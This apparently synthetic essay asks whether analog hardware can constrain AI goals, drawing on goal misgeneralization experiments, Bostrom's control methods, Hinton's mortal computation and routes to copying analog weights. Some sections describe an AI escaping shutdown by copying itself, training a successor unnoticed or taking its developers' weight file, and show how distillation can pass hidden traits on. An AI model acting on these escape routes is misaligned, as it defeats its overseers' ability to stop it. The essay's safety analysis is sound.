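# Whether hardware choice can constrain the goals of advanced AI systems

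## What would it mean for hardware to constrain an AI's goals?

Most proposals for making AI safer concern the data a system learns from, the rewards it gets in training, or the tests it must pass before release. A smaller body of work looks at the substrate, the physical material and devices that carry out the computation. Nearly all AI today runs on digital chips. *The ethics of analog AI* (Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues, 2026) argues that where dangerous abilities are likely to emerge, or would be catastrophic, AI built from analog circuits, which compute with continuous physical quantities such as voltage and current, seems the safer option. The argument rests mostly on how hard an analog system is to copy, to merge with other systems and to use outside its intended task. All of these could hold without any change in the system's goals. Whether a choice of hardware could also constrain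 the goals depends on what a goal is in such a system.

### Weights, and three things people call a goal

The systems at issue are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f (one common choice turns negative sums into zero). For unit j, with inputs x and weights w:

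output_j = f( Σ_i w_ij × x_i )

Designers choose the function and the wiring, but training sets the weights, which usually start out as random numbers. Designers also pick a training objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower. A program runs the network on examples, works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect that quantity, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that helps. If L is an error to lower and η is a small step size, the program repeatedly applies the rule w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w. What the network knows and is disposed to do ends up spread across the weights, and nobody writes a goal into it as a line of code.

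That leaves room for a gap between what designers trained for and what they got, as a small maze game shows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which the training objective is a reward the agent collects by acting. The maze holds keys and chests. Touching a key adds it to an inventory, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest brings reward.

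The training objective is to open chests. For an agent with that goal, collecting keys is an instrumental goal, something to pursue because it helps with something else. The learned goal is the outcome the trained agent actually steers towards, and it could not be identified from behaviour on the training levels. Chests outnumbered keys two to one there, so an agent that simply hoarded keys and occasionally ran into a chest would also score well. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. As far as anyone can tell from its behaviour, the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

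Instrumental goals depend on an agent's circumstances in a way that final goals do not. If an agent seeks chests and uses keys to open them, extra keys are worth nothing to it once it has all it can use, though it still seeks chests as much as before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made two relevant claims in *The superintelligent will*. One is that, with some caveats, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The other is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. If the second claim is right, much of what an advanced AI does will reflect its situation, including its hardware, as much as its final goal.

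Langosco and colleagues formally define what it means for an agent to "steer towards" a goal. They consider the path τ that the agent follows in an unfamiliar environment, and compare its probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, p_agt(τ), with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies that pursue nothing in particular, p_dev(τ). If p_agt(τ) is higher but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent has kept its competence and lost the intended goal. In a toy grid, an agent that walked reliably to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues concede that the method is impractical for large systems. The calculation depends on the agent's path and not on what the machine is made of, so on this definition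 an analog agent and a digital agent that behave alike in every environment have the same goal.

The difference between incompetence and a wrong goal matters for any claim about hardware. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model makes the agent more competent, but if its estimate of reward is skewed, this can make matters worse because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Hardware that degrades an AI's performance should likewise make it worse at pursuing a wrong goal without correcting the goal.

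Surprisingly small changes to the training data can shift a learned goal. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Agents did this far less often if the coin had been placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The reward was the same throughout, and only the placement of the coin varied. Changing the training data is therefore a much easier alternative against which to compare proposals for shaping goals through hardware.

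Finding out which goal an agent has learned is harder than changing it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that takes its title from the game, a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues learned more by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, which rules out "get to the wall" as its goal. Showing that a chip had changed an AI's goals would require similar care.

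### Digital, analog and neuromorphic hardware

Digital hardware computes with discrete symbols. A circuit treats a voltage above some threshold as a 1 and a voltage below another as a 0, so small differences between transistors disappear at every step. The instruction set architecture is a fixed list of the operations that a processor can carry out, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) describes this convention as the boundary between software and hardware. A program is a sequence of operations from the list, with rules for passing results from one to the next. Chips that differ in speed, size and internal design can implement the same list, and a program written for that list runs on all of them.

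On digital hardware, a network's weights are stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on a thousand compatible machines and get almost the same behaviour from each, apart from small rounding differences. Copying the file also copies whatever goal training has produced. Digital hardware is designed to work this way, which is why it seems at first unlikely to influence a model's goals.

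An analog chip can do the same arithmetic without symbols. The usual design for neural networks is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a small electrical component at every crossing. Each component has a conductance G, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages V along the rows. By Ohm's law the current through each component is its conductance times the voltage across it, and where the components of one column meet, their currents add up:

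I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i

This is the weighted sum from the neural network, with conductances in place of weights. Suppose a column has two components of 2 and 3 microsiemens (the unit of conductance) and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The currents are 0.2 and 0.6 microamperes, and the wire carries 0.8. Nobody has fetched a number from memory or multiplied anything; the answer is a current that one can measure. (A conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly use a pair of components for each weight and subtract.)

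The weights are now physical properties of one particular object. If the components on a second chip come out at 2.1 and 2.8 microsiemens after an attempt to set them to the same values, the same inputs give 0.77, and there is no threshold to remove the difference. Kiener and colleagues point out that analog computation is very precise in theory, but that noise, the environment and imperfect components limit it in practice. How closely a trained network is tied to its chip depends on where it was trained. If engineers train it on a digital computer and then set the conductances to match, the original file still exists. A network that learns in the circuit itself can come to rely on that circuit's quirks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the learned computation dies with its device.

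Neuromorphic hardware takes its design from the brain, often with units that communicate in brief spikes. Although people often use "neuromorphic" to mean analog, Kiener and colleagues note that such hardware can be digital, analog or a mixture, while many analog AI chips run conventional networks without spikes. A result about neuromorphic chips may therefore not apply to analog ones. Spikes do not themselves prevent copying, because a digital neuromorphic chip still stores its weights as numbers.

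### Limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it wants

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* divides methods for controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. The capability control methods are boxing (confining the system physically or restricting its channels to the outside), incentives, stunting (limiting its intellect or its information) and tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger. The motivation selection methods are writing the goal or rules down directly, giving the system goals of modest scope, having it work out suitable values by a specified procedure, and augmentation, which starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent.

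In this scheme, hardware limits are a form of stunting. Bostrom's example is an AI on a machine that is slow or short of memory. He argues that with too little stunting the system may find a way to make itself more intelligent, and with too much it is just another piece of dumb software, so he would use hardware limits as an auxiliary measure during development. Among the motivation methods, augmentation is the closest to a choice of substrate, because the candidates include enhanced and emulated human brains. But the acceptable motives there come from the person the process starts with. An emulation could run on a digital computer, and the hope is that the person's values would survive the move.

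Incentives fit the division awkwardly because they don't change the AI's goal and need not reduce its abilities. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, distinguished three things one can change: an agent's goal, how it works out what will achieve that goal, and the world, so that different actions achieve it. A later essay on *option control* makes a similar distinction. It treats an agent's options as depending on both its capabilities and its environment, and separates control over each. Hardware can belong to either category, because it sets how fast an AI can think and also determines what happens to the AI if someone cuts the power, which the AI has to plan around.

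Kiener and colleagues take up Bostrom's side of the question for analog chips and reach a different conclusion for each of the two classes. They argue that analog AI has advantages for containment and for limiting capability, but that digital AI is better suited to conforming reliably to particular values, because digital behaviour is repeatable and analog behaviour drifts with noise and conditions. Their argument is philosophical and rests on the general properties of the circuits, not on experiments. Still, it suggests that the properties that make an AI hard to copy could also make its goals harder to set.

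### Four things that hardware could affect

The claim that hardware constrains an AI's goals could therefore mean any of these:

1. Hardware affects which behaviours are possible at all.
2. Hardware affects which goals training tends to produce.
3. Hardware affects which actions serve a goal once the system has it.
4. Hardware affects who can copy, run or stop the system.

Limits on what a system can do constrain its goals mostly by ruling some out. A circuit too small to tell a key from a chest cannot support a goal about either, and one that cannot plan beyond the next second cannot support a goal that takes a year to achieve. These limits do not determine which of the remaining goals the system has, and they also tend to remove useful abilities.

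It would be more interesting to discover that hardware affects what training produces. Langosco and colleagues argue that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, which are built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In one of their mazes, the reward during training was always a yellow line. When the trained agent was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the learner. Noise and limited precision in an analog circuit might alter these biases. If so, the same reward and data could produce a different goal on a different chip, and someone would then have to show that the new goal was safer.

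When hardware changes only which actions serve a goal, the goal itself stays the same. Suppose the key-hoarder ran on a device that no one could copy. It would still want keys, but losing that device would now end the hoarding for good, and a sufficiently capable planner might act on this. Control over copying, running and stopping an AI is even less related to what the AI wants, because it concerns what people can do to the system. This kind of control includes chips that enforce rules about which software they will run, and these chips could be entirely digital.

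Only the limits on possible behaviour and the tendencies of training bear on what an AI ultimately wants. The other two could still matter a great deal for safety, but evidence for them is not evidence about goals. Each of the four needs its own test. To test for an effect on training, one would compare the learned goals of systems that differ only in their hardware. To test for an effect on who controls the system, one would ask whether a determined owner, a thief or the AI itself could get round the restriction.

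## Does analog hardware stop a trained AI from being copied?

Analog hardware makes a trained network harder to copy. How much harder depends mainly on whether the network learned inside the circuit or engineers loaded its weights from a digital file. Hinton's idea of mortal computation is about the first case, and most of the hope that analog AI would be hard to copy is based on that idea.

### How a computation becomes mortal

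Hinton came to the idea by thinking about cost rather than safety. In a May 2023 lecture (abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), he pointed out that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture so that the same computation runs identically on physically different machines. This is essential if people are to tell a computer exactly what to do, but it matters less for a network that learns, since nobody specified its weights. One could instead build cheap, low-power circuits from components that vary, and let learning find settings that work in each circuit. At NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, he had suggested that people might even "grow" such hardware. ZDNET reported his example of something like GPT-3, an early large language model, running in a toaster on a few watts and costing one dollar.

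A small example shows what happens to the weights. Suppose a unit on device A has inputs of 1 and 2, and weights of 1.00 and −0.50. Its output is:

1.00 × 1 − 0.50 × 2 = 0

The next unit responds only to signals above 0.05, so it stays silent. Now suppose that someone writes the same two weights into device B, where the first component comes out 5% high and the second 5% low:

1.05 × 1 − 0.475 × 2 = +0.10

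When component errors push a unit's input sum over its threshold, the unit responds when it should not. In a deep network, the mistake then enters the sums of the next layer, whose components have their own errors.

Device B could have learned the task through its own training. A training procedure that runs on B only has to reduce the error in the output, which doesn't require measuring the errors in the components. It might produce nominal weights of about 0.952 and −0.526, which B's imperfections turn into 1.00 and −0.50. But these nominal weights give an output of about −0.10 on device A, which needs different ones.

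Errors this simple are easy to measure and correct. Hinton has in mind hardware with many odd properties that nobody has catalogued, and a learning procedure that can exploit them "without having a good model of those properties". Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how every weight affects the error, needs such a model because it works backwards through the known behaviour of each unit. A procedure without one could change a single weight slightly, run the circuit and keep the change if the error falls. This would work on any device, but testing each weight once in a network with a trillion weights would take a trillion trials. Hinton proposed a less crude method at NeurIPS, the forward-forward algorithm, which also does without backpropagation. But in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* he says that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure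 yet found for analog hardware.

Hinton allows one way to save what such a device has learned before it fails. A younger device can practise imitating the older one's outputs, though he describes this as slow and painful. At NeurIPS, he gave the example of a phone that would have to start off as a "baby cell phone" and learn how to be a phone.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, described a circuit that depended on physical effects nobody had designed into it. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a user can reconfigure by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10 × 10 corner of cells, configured by 1,800 bits, with no clock and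 no external components. Many people thought this could not work. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson did not design the circuit. He used a genetic algorithm, which began with 50 random strings of bits and loaded each in turn into the real chip. It played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

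fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

The constants k₁ and k₂ ensure that a circuit that just passes its input through scores zero. The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining good strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. It never used any information about how the chip works, so it is an example of the kind of learning that Hinton's proposal requires.

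The best of the original random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes were gone by about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but fixing them still made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Although the chip was digital, the circuit used its logic gates as groups of transistors with continuous voltages, not to do logic.

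The 1,800 bits are easy to copy, but they don't fully describe the circuit, because its behaviour also depends on stray effects in one piece of silicon. Thompson expected that the same bits might well fail on another chip of the same model. In this paper he tried a milder test, loading the final population into a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and the population recovered perfect performance after 100 more generations, about a fortieth of the time evolution had taken from scratch. Temperature also affected the circuit, which had evolved at around 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and made occasional errors at 43.0°C and 23.5°C.

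So the experiment supports Hinton's claim that learning will exploit unmodelled physics, but it gives less support to the idea that the result is tied to the hardware it was trained on, because an imperfect copy was a very good starting point for a perfect one. It is hard to know how this would scale. A large network has more redundancy than 32 cells, which should help, but it also has many more layers in which errors can build up.

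Thompson saw the dependence on one chip as a defect to remove. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked across all of them would score well. He was not certain that this would succeed. If it did, the circuits would presumably lose any advantage they got from one chip's peculiarities. Dependence on one chip is therefore partly a design choice, and an engineer designing a mass-produced product has good reason to avoid it.

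### Sharing weights and teaching by example

Digital copies of a network can pool what they learn. Suppose two copies both have a weight of 0.50. Based on its own data, one copy would raise the weight by 0.04 and the other would lower it by 0.02. They average the changes and both move to 0.51, so each benefits from data it has never seen. Hinton describes thousands of identical agents studying thousands of different datasets, and says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

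Averaging works only when a given weight does the same job in every copy. Device A had learned nominal weights of 1.00 and −0.50, and device B had learned 0.952 and −0.526. Each device gave the correct output with its own weights, but the averages, 0.976 and −0.513, produce incorrect outputs of about −0.05 on A and +0.05 on B. The damage is worse if the two devices have learned separately for a long time, since a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other.

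Distillation avoids the problem because it doesn't copy the weights. The student model is adjusted, in whatever way its own hardware permits, until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Hinton objects that this transfers very little information. *Geoffrey Hinton*, an online summary of his account of language models, puts the content of a sentence at about 100 bits. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, equivalent to 160 billion sentences. At one sentence every five seconds, transferring that much information would take about 25,000 years. Hinton's own figure for weight sharing is lower: CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, or about one bit per connection. Transferring that amount through sentences at the same rate would take about 1,600 years.

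These numbers compare message sizes, and a bit of a weight file need not contain a bit of knowledge. The comparison also understates distillation between machines, because a neural network can give its student much more information than a sentence contains. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 16 bits for each probability, this is 1.6 million bits per step, so ten million steps would match the size of the weight file. Most of these probabilities are close to zero and carry little information, so the real advantage is much smaller than the raw count suggests. Still, one can't infer how slowly analog machines would teach each other from how slowly people do, because the speed depends heavily on whether the student receives the full probabilities or only the words.

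Hinton concludes from the contrast that digital AI will probably win. He made this case in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford, according to Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*. Notes on a lecture he gave in Toronto in 2025, titled *Frontiers of AI*, add that digital computation is preferable if enough energy is available. He worries that digital systems will end up far more capable than people. Someone who shares this worry might want to keep AI on hardware that lacks these advantages, although that AI would learn more slowly than its digital competitors.

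### The safety case for limited copying

Kiener and colleagues make roughly this argument, starting from the off-switch. A highly advanced AI might see the switch as a threat to its objectives and copy itself onto other machines before anyone could press it. This danger is much smaller if the AI's weights are hard to move between devices.

They also claim that analog systems are easier to confine, because their programs are fixed in the hardware and suited to special tasks, which limits unintended contact with the outside world. Dangerous abilities might emerge when someone combines several AI systems, and analog systems are harder to combine because their hardware is distinctive. They also say that analog networks cannot use data parallelism, which means training identical copies on different data and combining the results.

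An exchange on the forum LessWrong helps to show why copying and pooling might matter so much. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) argued that AI was unlikely to improve itself by several orders of magnitude within days. A commenter, Mishka, replied with a slower scenario in which a company builds an artificial researcher as good as its own technical staff and runs enough varied copies of it to match the diversity of its teams. People and AIs then work together, partly on building better artificial researchers. This scenario depends on additional researchers being nearly free once the first one exists. With mortal hardware, the company would have to train each one, or at least teach it. Another comment in the discussion notes in passing that current digital minds are easy to copy but future analog ones may be harder to copy.

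The claim about copying seems the best supported of the four because it follows directly from the differences between devices. The claim that analog AI must be narrow is less clear. A crossbar calculates weighted sums whatever the network is for, and a chatbot in a toaster would be a general-purpose system on analog hardware. Many analog circuits today serve a single task, but variation between devices doesn't require this.

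Even if two analog systems can't merge their weights, they could still send each other messages, divide up a task or check each other's work, much as people do. Data parallelism becomes less feasible the more the devices differ. If two devices differ by only 5%, start from the same settings and stay in step, a shared change of +0.04 becomes 0.042 on one of them, which is probably close enough to be useful. Pooling changes looks much less feasible with hardware grown without anyone knowing its exact properties.

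Limits on copying also apply to an AI that people want to copy. Once developers have tested a digital model, they can be confident that every copy has the same weights, but devices that learned separately would each need their own tests. In discussing the EU's AI Act, Kiener and colleagues acknowledge that analog systems may need more frequent checks and recalibration. They also note that analog hardware is often hard to reprogram, which makes it impractical to erase personal data from it. This could also make it harder for engineers to remove a dangerous skill. And because the system is a physical object, it can be stolen or tampered with.

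### Ways to copy an analog system anyway

Hinton's critics mostly accept that an exact copy is impossible and doubt that anyone needs one. The LessWrong user the gears to ascension (*Hinton*, 2023) argued that Hinton overestimates the obstacle. Engineers could scan the chip with the sort of equipment they use on ordinary processors, and train another AI to convert the scan into settings for a new device. The replica would be inexact, since a system that has learned to use its own errors will behave differently without them. But one could then distil the original into the replica, and probably get a better result than distillation alone would give. Thompson's move across the chip followed a similar pattern on a tiny scale, with a rough transfer and then a short period of adaptation.

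An engineer may also be able to reconstruct the weights without scanning, by measuring the device's outputs. Device B outputs 1.05 when given the inputs 1 and 0, and −0.475 when given 0 and 1. These two readings give the weights that B is actually using, including the effects of its imperfections, so the engineer can adjust another device until it gives the same readings.

The method scales well because probing one row of a crossbar produces a reading in every column. A crossbar of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights and needs only 1,000 probes. A trillion weights would fill a million such crossbars and need a billion probes, which would take about 17 minutes if they ran one after another at a microsecond each. Noise would lengthen this, because averaging repeated readings reduces random noise only by the square root of the number of readings. Ten times the precision would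 therefore take 100 times as many probes, or about 28 hours.

This calculation favours the copier by assuming separate access to the inputs and outputs of every crossbar. If the designers left no such connections, the copier would have to work through the network from whichever points are accessible, and errors in the early layers would affect the estimates for later ones. Measurement also records only what a device does under the test conditions. In Thompson's circuit, some important influences didn't travel through the wires, and the behaviour changed with room temperature.

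A copier who finds all this too difficult can distil the analog system into a digital one, which is expensive but only has to be done once. Let C be the cost of the distillation and c the much smaller cost of copying a file. Teaching n devices separately costs n × C, whereas distilling once and copying the digital student n times costs C + n × c. For a thousand copies, the first method costs nearly a thousand times as much. The copier needs access to the original's outputs and a digital computer large enough to run the student, but does not need to understand the original device. If the aim is to make more analog machines, the digital student can serve as the teacher for all of them, though training each one would still add to the cost.

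Some sceptics therefore think a small research field could solve the problem of mortality in a few years if a model were ever worth the effort. That seems plausible for an owner with physical access to the device and plenty of time. However, both sides were arguing about machines that nobody had built, and Hinton's supporters can reply that slow, expensive copying is still an obstacle. A digital file of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits is two terabytes, which can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, with no special equipment and no loss. Copying an analog model by measurement requires physical access to the chip. Distillation requires many queries and a training run, both of which a watchful operator has some chance of noticing.

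The delay would matter most in the emergency that Kiener and colleagues describe, where an AI tries to get out before someone switches it off. Because it could not just send its weights to another machine, it would have to find computing power elsewhere and train a successor there, presumably over days or weeks, without the operators noticing. An AI that had been free to communicate with the outside world for a year would have had much more opportunity to do this. Copying is also likely to be harder the more a design relies on the quirks of its hardware, so the cheapest and most efficient analog systems might be the hardest to copy.

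### Weights learned on the chip and weights written to it

All of this assumes that the network exists only inside the device. The gears to ascension pointed out, in the comments under the same post, that mortality isn't necessary for most of the gains Hinton wants. Much of the overhead of current parallel chips comes from moving data around. A chip that stores each weight where it does the arithmetic avoids this overhead, even if the weights came from somewhere else.

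A crossbar is such a chip. Engineers can train a network with backpropagation on digital machines, write the weights into the crossbar as conductances, then check each component and adjust any that are wrong. They can also simulate device errors during the digital training, so that the network learns to tolerate them. This is called hardware-aware training, and like Thompson's plan to evolve circuits on ten chips at once, it makes the result portable.

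Kiener and colleagues cite an IBM inference chip as one example of analog AI. Inference means running a network that has already been trained, so such a chip does not have to learn, and its weights normally come from outside. Kiener and colleagues also mention on-chip learning as an attraction of neuromorphic vision systems, which could adapt to their surroundings after installation. Hinton conceded at NeurIPS that very few people interested in analog computation were willing to give up immortality, because they wanted their hardware to do the same thing every time.

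If the weights came from a file, analog hardware does much less to prevent copying. A thief may struggle to extract the network from a stolen chip, but anyone who steals the file can run the network on digital hardware or write it into more chips. An AI running on the chip would also find it hard to send out its own weights, but it could copy the file instead if it gained access to the computer where the developers keep it. Preventing copying then depends on securing the file, which developers of digital AI already have to do.

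Developers could delete the file after writing it to the chip, but they have strong commercial reasons to keep it. Analog components age and drift, and the file is the easiest way to restore or replace a chip. An outsider would also have difficulty confirming that no backup existed.

Many systems might fall between the two extremes, with weights that are loaded from a file and then keep changing on the device. If the device fails, its owner can reload the file and lose only what the device has learned since. The more a system learns in use, the more mortal it is. A household robot might lose a few weeks of familiarity with one kitchen. An AI that had spent years doing research might lose most of what made it valuable, and it might also have become very different from the version its developers tested.

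### What a distilled copy inherits

A distilled student may differ from its teacher in ways that matter for safety. Training on human writing is already a large example of distillation, if one accepts Cannell's description of it as distilling human minds into neural networks. He says the resulting systems reproduce human cognitive biases. Brains are mortal hardware in Hinton's sense, because one person's neural connection strengths are useless in another person's head, yet much of what people know has passed into digital machines through text alone. Knowledge that people never put into words, including many practical skills, is much harder to pass on this way.

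Distillation copies mistakes as well as knowledge, because the student is trained to give the teacher's answer even when it is wrong. Goals are more complicated. Suppose the teacher is the key-hoarding agent from Langosco and colleagues' maze, and the student sees only how it behaves in levels where chests are plentiful. The student could match that behaviour by learning to hoard keys or by learning to collect keys in order to open chests. The examples fit both goals, so a student with different hardware might have different tendencies and learn the second. The difference would not show until the student faced levels with more keys than chests. If the student also saw the teacher's behaviour in those levels during training, it would be much more likely to copy the hoarding.

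There is also a way for a trait to pass through examples that seem to have nothing to do with it. Suppose the teacher and student begin as identical networks with the same weights. The teacher then acquires some trait through a small change in its weights, Δ_T. For any set of inputs, let J be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs on those inputs shift by approximately J × Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the new outputs, its own weights change by:

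Δ_S = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ_T

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η × |J × Δ_T|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student therefore moves partly towards the teacher's new weights or, at worst, not towards them at all. In a unit with two inputs, for example, the trait might be an increase of 0.10 in the first weight. The student trains only on examples where both inputs are 1, for which the teacher's output is 0.10 higher than before. With a step size of 0.5, the student raises both of its weights by 0.05. When it then receives the first input alone, which it never saw in training, its output rises by 0.05, half the teacher's increase. A large network uses the same weights for many purposes, so examples about one subject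 can pass on part of a change that concerned another. The student picks up none of the change if the examples don't involve the altered weights.

The result depends on the shared starting point. If the student is a different network, it has its own table of derivatives, so the expression is no longer a square and the student's step may move it towards or away from the teacher's weights. The calculation also covers only small changes, and longer training could turn out differently.

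Two analog devices never have exactly the same effective weights, so they meet this condition only approximately. If their components differ by 5%, the approximation may be good enough for some hidden influence to pass. There is little reason to expect any to pass to hardware that grew differently and learned from scratch. Such a device would give some protection against traits hidden in unrelated data, but it could still learn a bad habit or goal that showed plainly in the teacher's behaviour.

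## Can a change of hardware change what an AI wants?

There is a short argument that hardware cannot rule out any goal. A digital machine could do whatever an analog one does, and vice versa. If an agent's goal depends only on its behavior, as in Langosco and colleagues' definition, then any goal possible on one kind of hardware is possible on the other. The argument mostly works, but hardware might still make some goals much more likely than others.

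### Imitating an analog machine on a digital one

Suppose the voltages in an analog chip range from 0 to 1 volt, with random noise of about 3.9 millivolts, or 1/256 of the range. The circuit can't reliably distinguish two voltages that differ by much less than the noise, so only about 256 levels are useful. Since 2⁸ = 256, each voltage carries about 8 bits of information.

A digital machine that stored exactly 8 bits would round each voltage to steps as coarse as the noise, and this could add a noticeable error. Two more bits almost remove the problem. With 10 bits, the steps are just under 1 millivolt and the typical rounding error is 0.28 millivolts. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is:

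√(3.906² + 0.282²) ≈ 3.916 millivolts

This is about a quarter of a percent more than the original noise. The digital machine also needs random numbers to stand in for the noise. It only has to give each output the same probability as the analog chip does. It won't produce the same sequence of outputs as the chip, but the chip wouldn't repeat its own sequence either.

The simulated noise must also have the right pattern. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) explains that noise from each component travels along the network's connections and may be independent or shared between components. If a unit averages 100 inputs that each have 1 millivolt of noise, 0.1 millivolts remain when the noise is independent, but the full 1 millivolt remains when it has a common cause, such as an unsteady power supply. A simulation that confused the two would misjudge the noise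 by a factor of ten.

Analog circuits also differ from digital programs in changing continuously rather than in steps. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) compares programs of both kinds for dx/dt = −λx, which describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. The analog program is a loop of wiring in which a component called an integrator receives its own output multiplied by λ. The digital program subtracts 0.01 × λ × x from x at each step. If λ is 1 and x starts at 1, the digital answer after one unit of time is 0.3660, compared with an exact value of 0.3679. This error is less than half the noise in the 8-bit chip, and steps a tenth as long would make it about ten times smaller.

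### Imitating a digital machine on an analog one

In a sense, engineers already build digital systems from analog ones, because a digital chip is a circuit with continuous voltages plus thresholds. An analog system that was free to include thresholds could therefore run any digital policy.

The thresholds aren't strictly necessary. Ulmann and colleagues describe a model of an analog computer that Claude Shannon proposed in 1941, built only from constants, adders, multipliers and integrators. For functions on a bounded range of inputs, it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, to any desired accuracy. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, with unlimited memory.)

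Noise makes this direction harder. Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* proves that any reasonable kind of noise, however small, reduces an analog network to the power of a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Longer running times don't help. The limits are even tighter with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Maass and Sontag's *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages* shows that a recurrent network, whose outputs feed back into it, can't tell whether a string of 0s and 1s began with a 0 if the string can be any length.

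The task requires the network to remember one symbol while it reads the rest. Gaussian noise always has some chance of pushing the memory from one value to the other. If the chance p is one in a million at each step, the probability that the memory is still right after a million steps is:

½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) ≈ 0.57

This is little better than a coin toss. But if p were 10⁻²⁰, the memory would almost certainly survive a million steps, and engineers can reduce p by storing the symbol in several places. The theorem applies because the string can be arbitrarily long.

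Being a finite automaton is also less limiting than it sounds. Any real digital computer is one too, because its memory is finite, but a single gigabyte allows 2 to the power of 8 billion states. Ulmann and colleagues report that the memory of a Turing machine corresponds to the precision an analog machine must maintain in its quantities. An analog chip with a fixed amount of noise therefore behaves like a digital chip with a fixed amount of memory. A noisy chip without thresholds might be bad at retaining a plan for a year, but this would hinder an AI with good long-term goals as much as one with bad ones.

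### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that physical quantities have finite precision. According to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021), networks with whole-number weights and simple on-off units are equivalent to finite automata, and networks with fractional weights and continuous outputs are equivalent to Turing machines. Without the limit on precision, networks could have arbitrary real weights and in theory go beyond Turing machines, because the infinitely many digits of a real number could encode the answers to problems that no program can solve.

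No one can build such a network. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that modelling a quantity with a real number doesn't give the quantity infinitely many digits. Biologists use real numbers to model animal populations, even though animals come in whole numbers. Ulmann and colleagues add that the extra power disappears if the computation must tolerate arbitrarily small disturbances. Kiener and colleagues discuss a related model, the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, which works with exact real numbers and can avoid some errors that digital computers make. They accept that it cannot physically exist but leave open how closely practical analog hardware could approximate it. A closer approximation would not be much harder to imitate digitally, because for each extra decimal digit of precision the analog designer must cut the noise by a factor of ten,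 while the imitator needs only three or four more bits.

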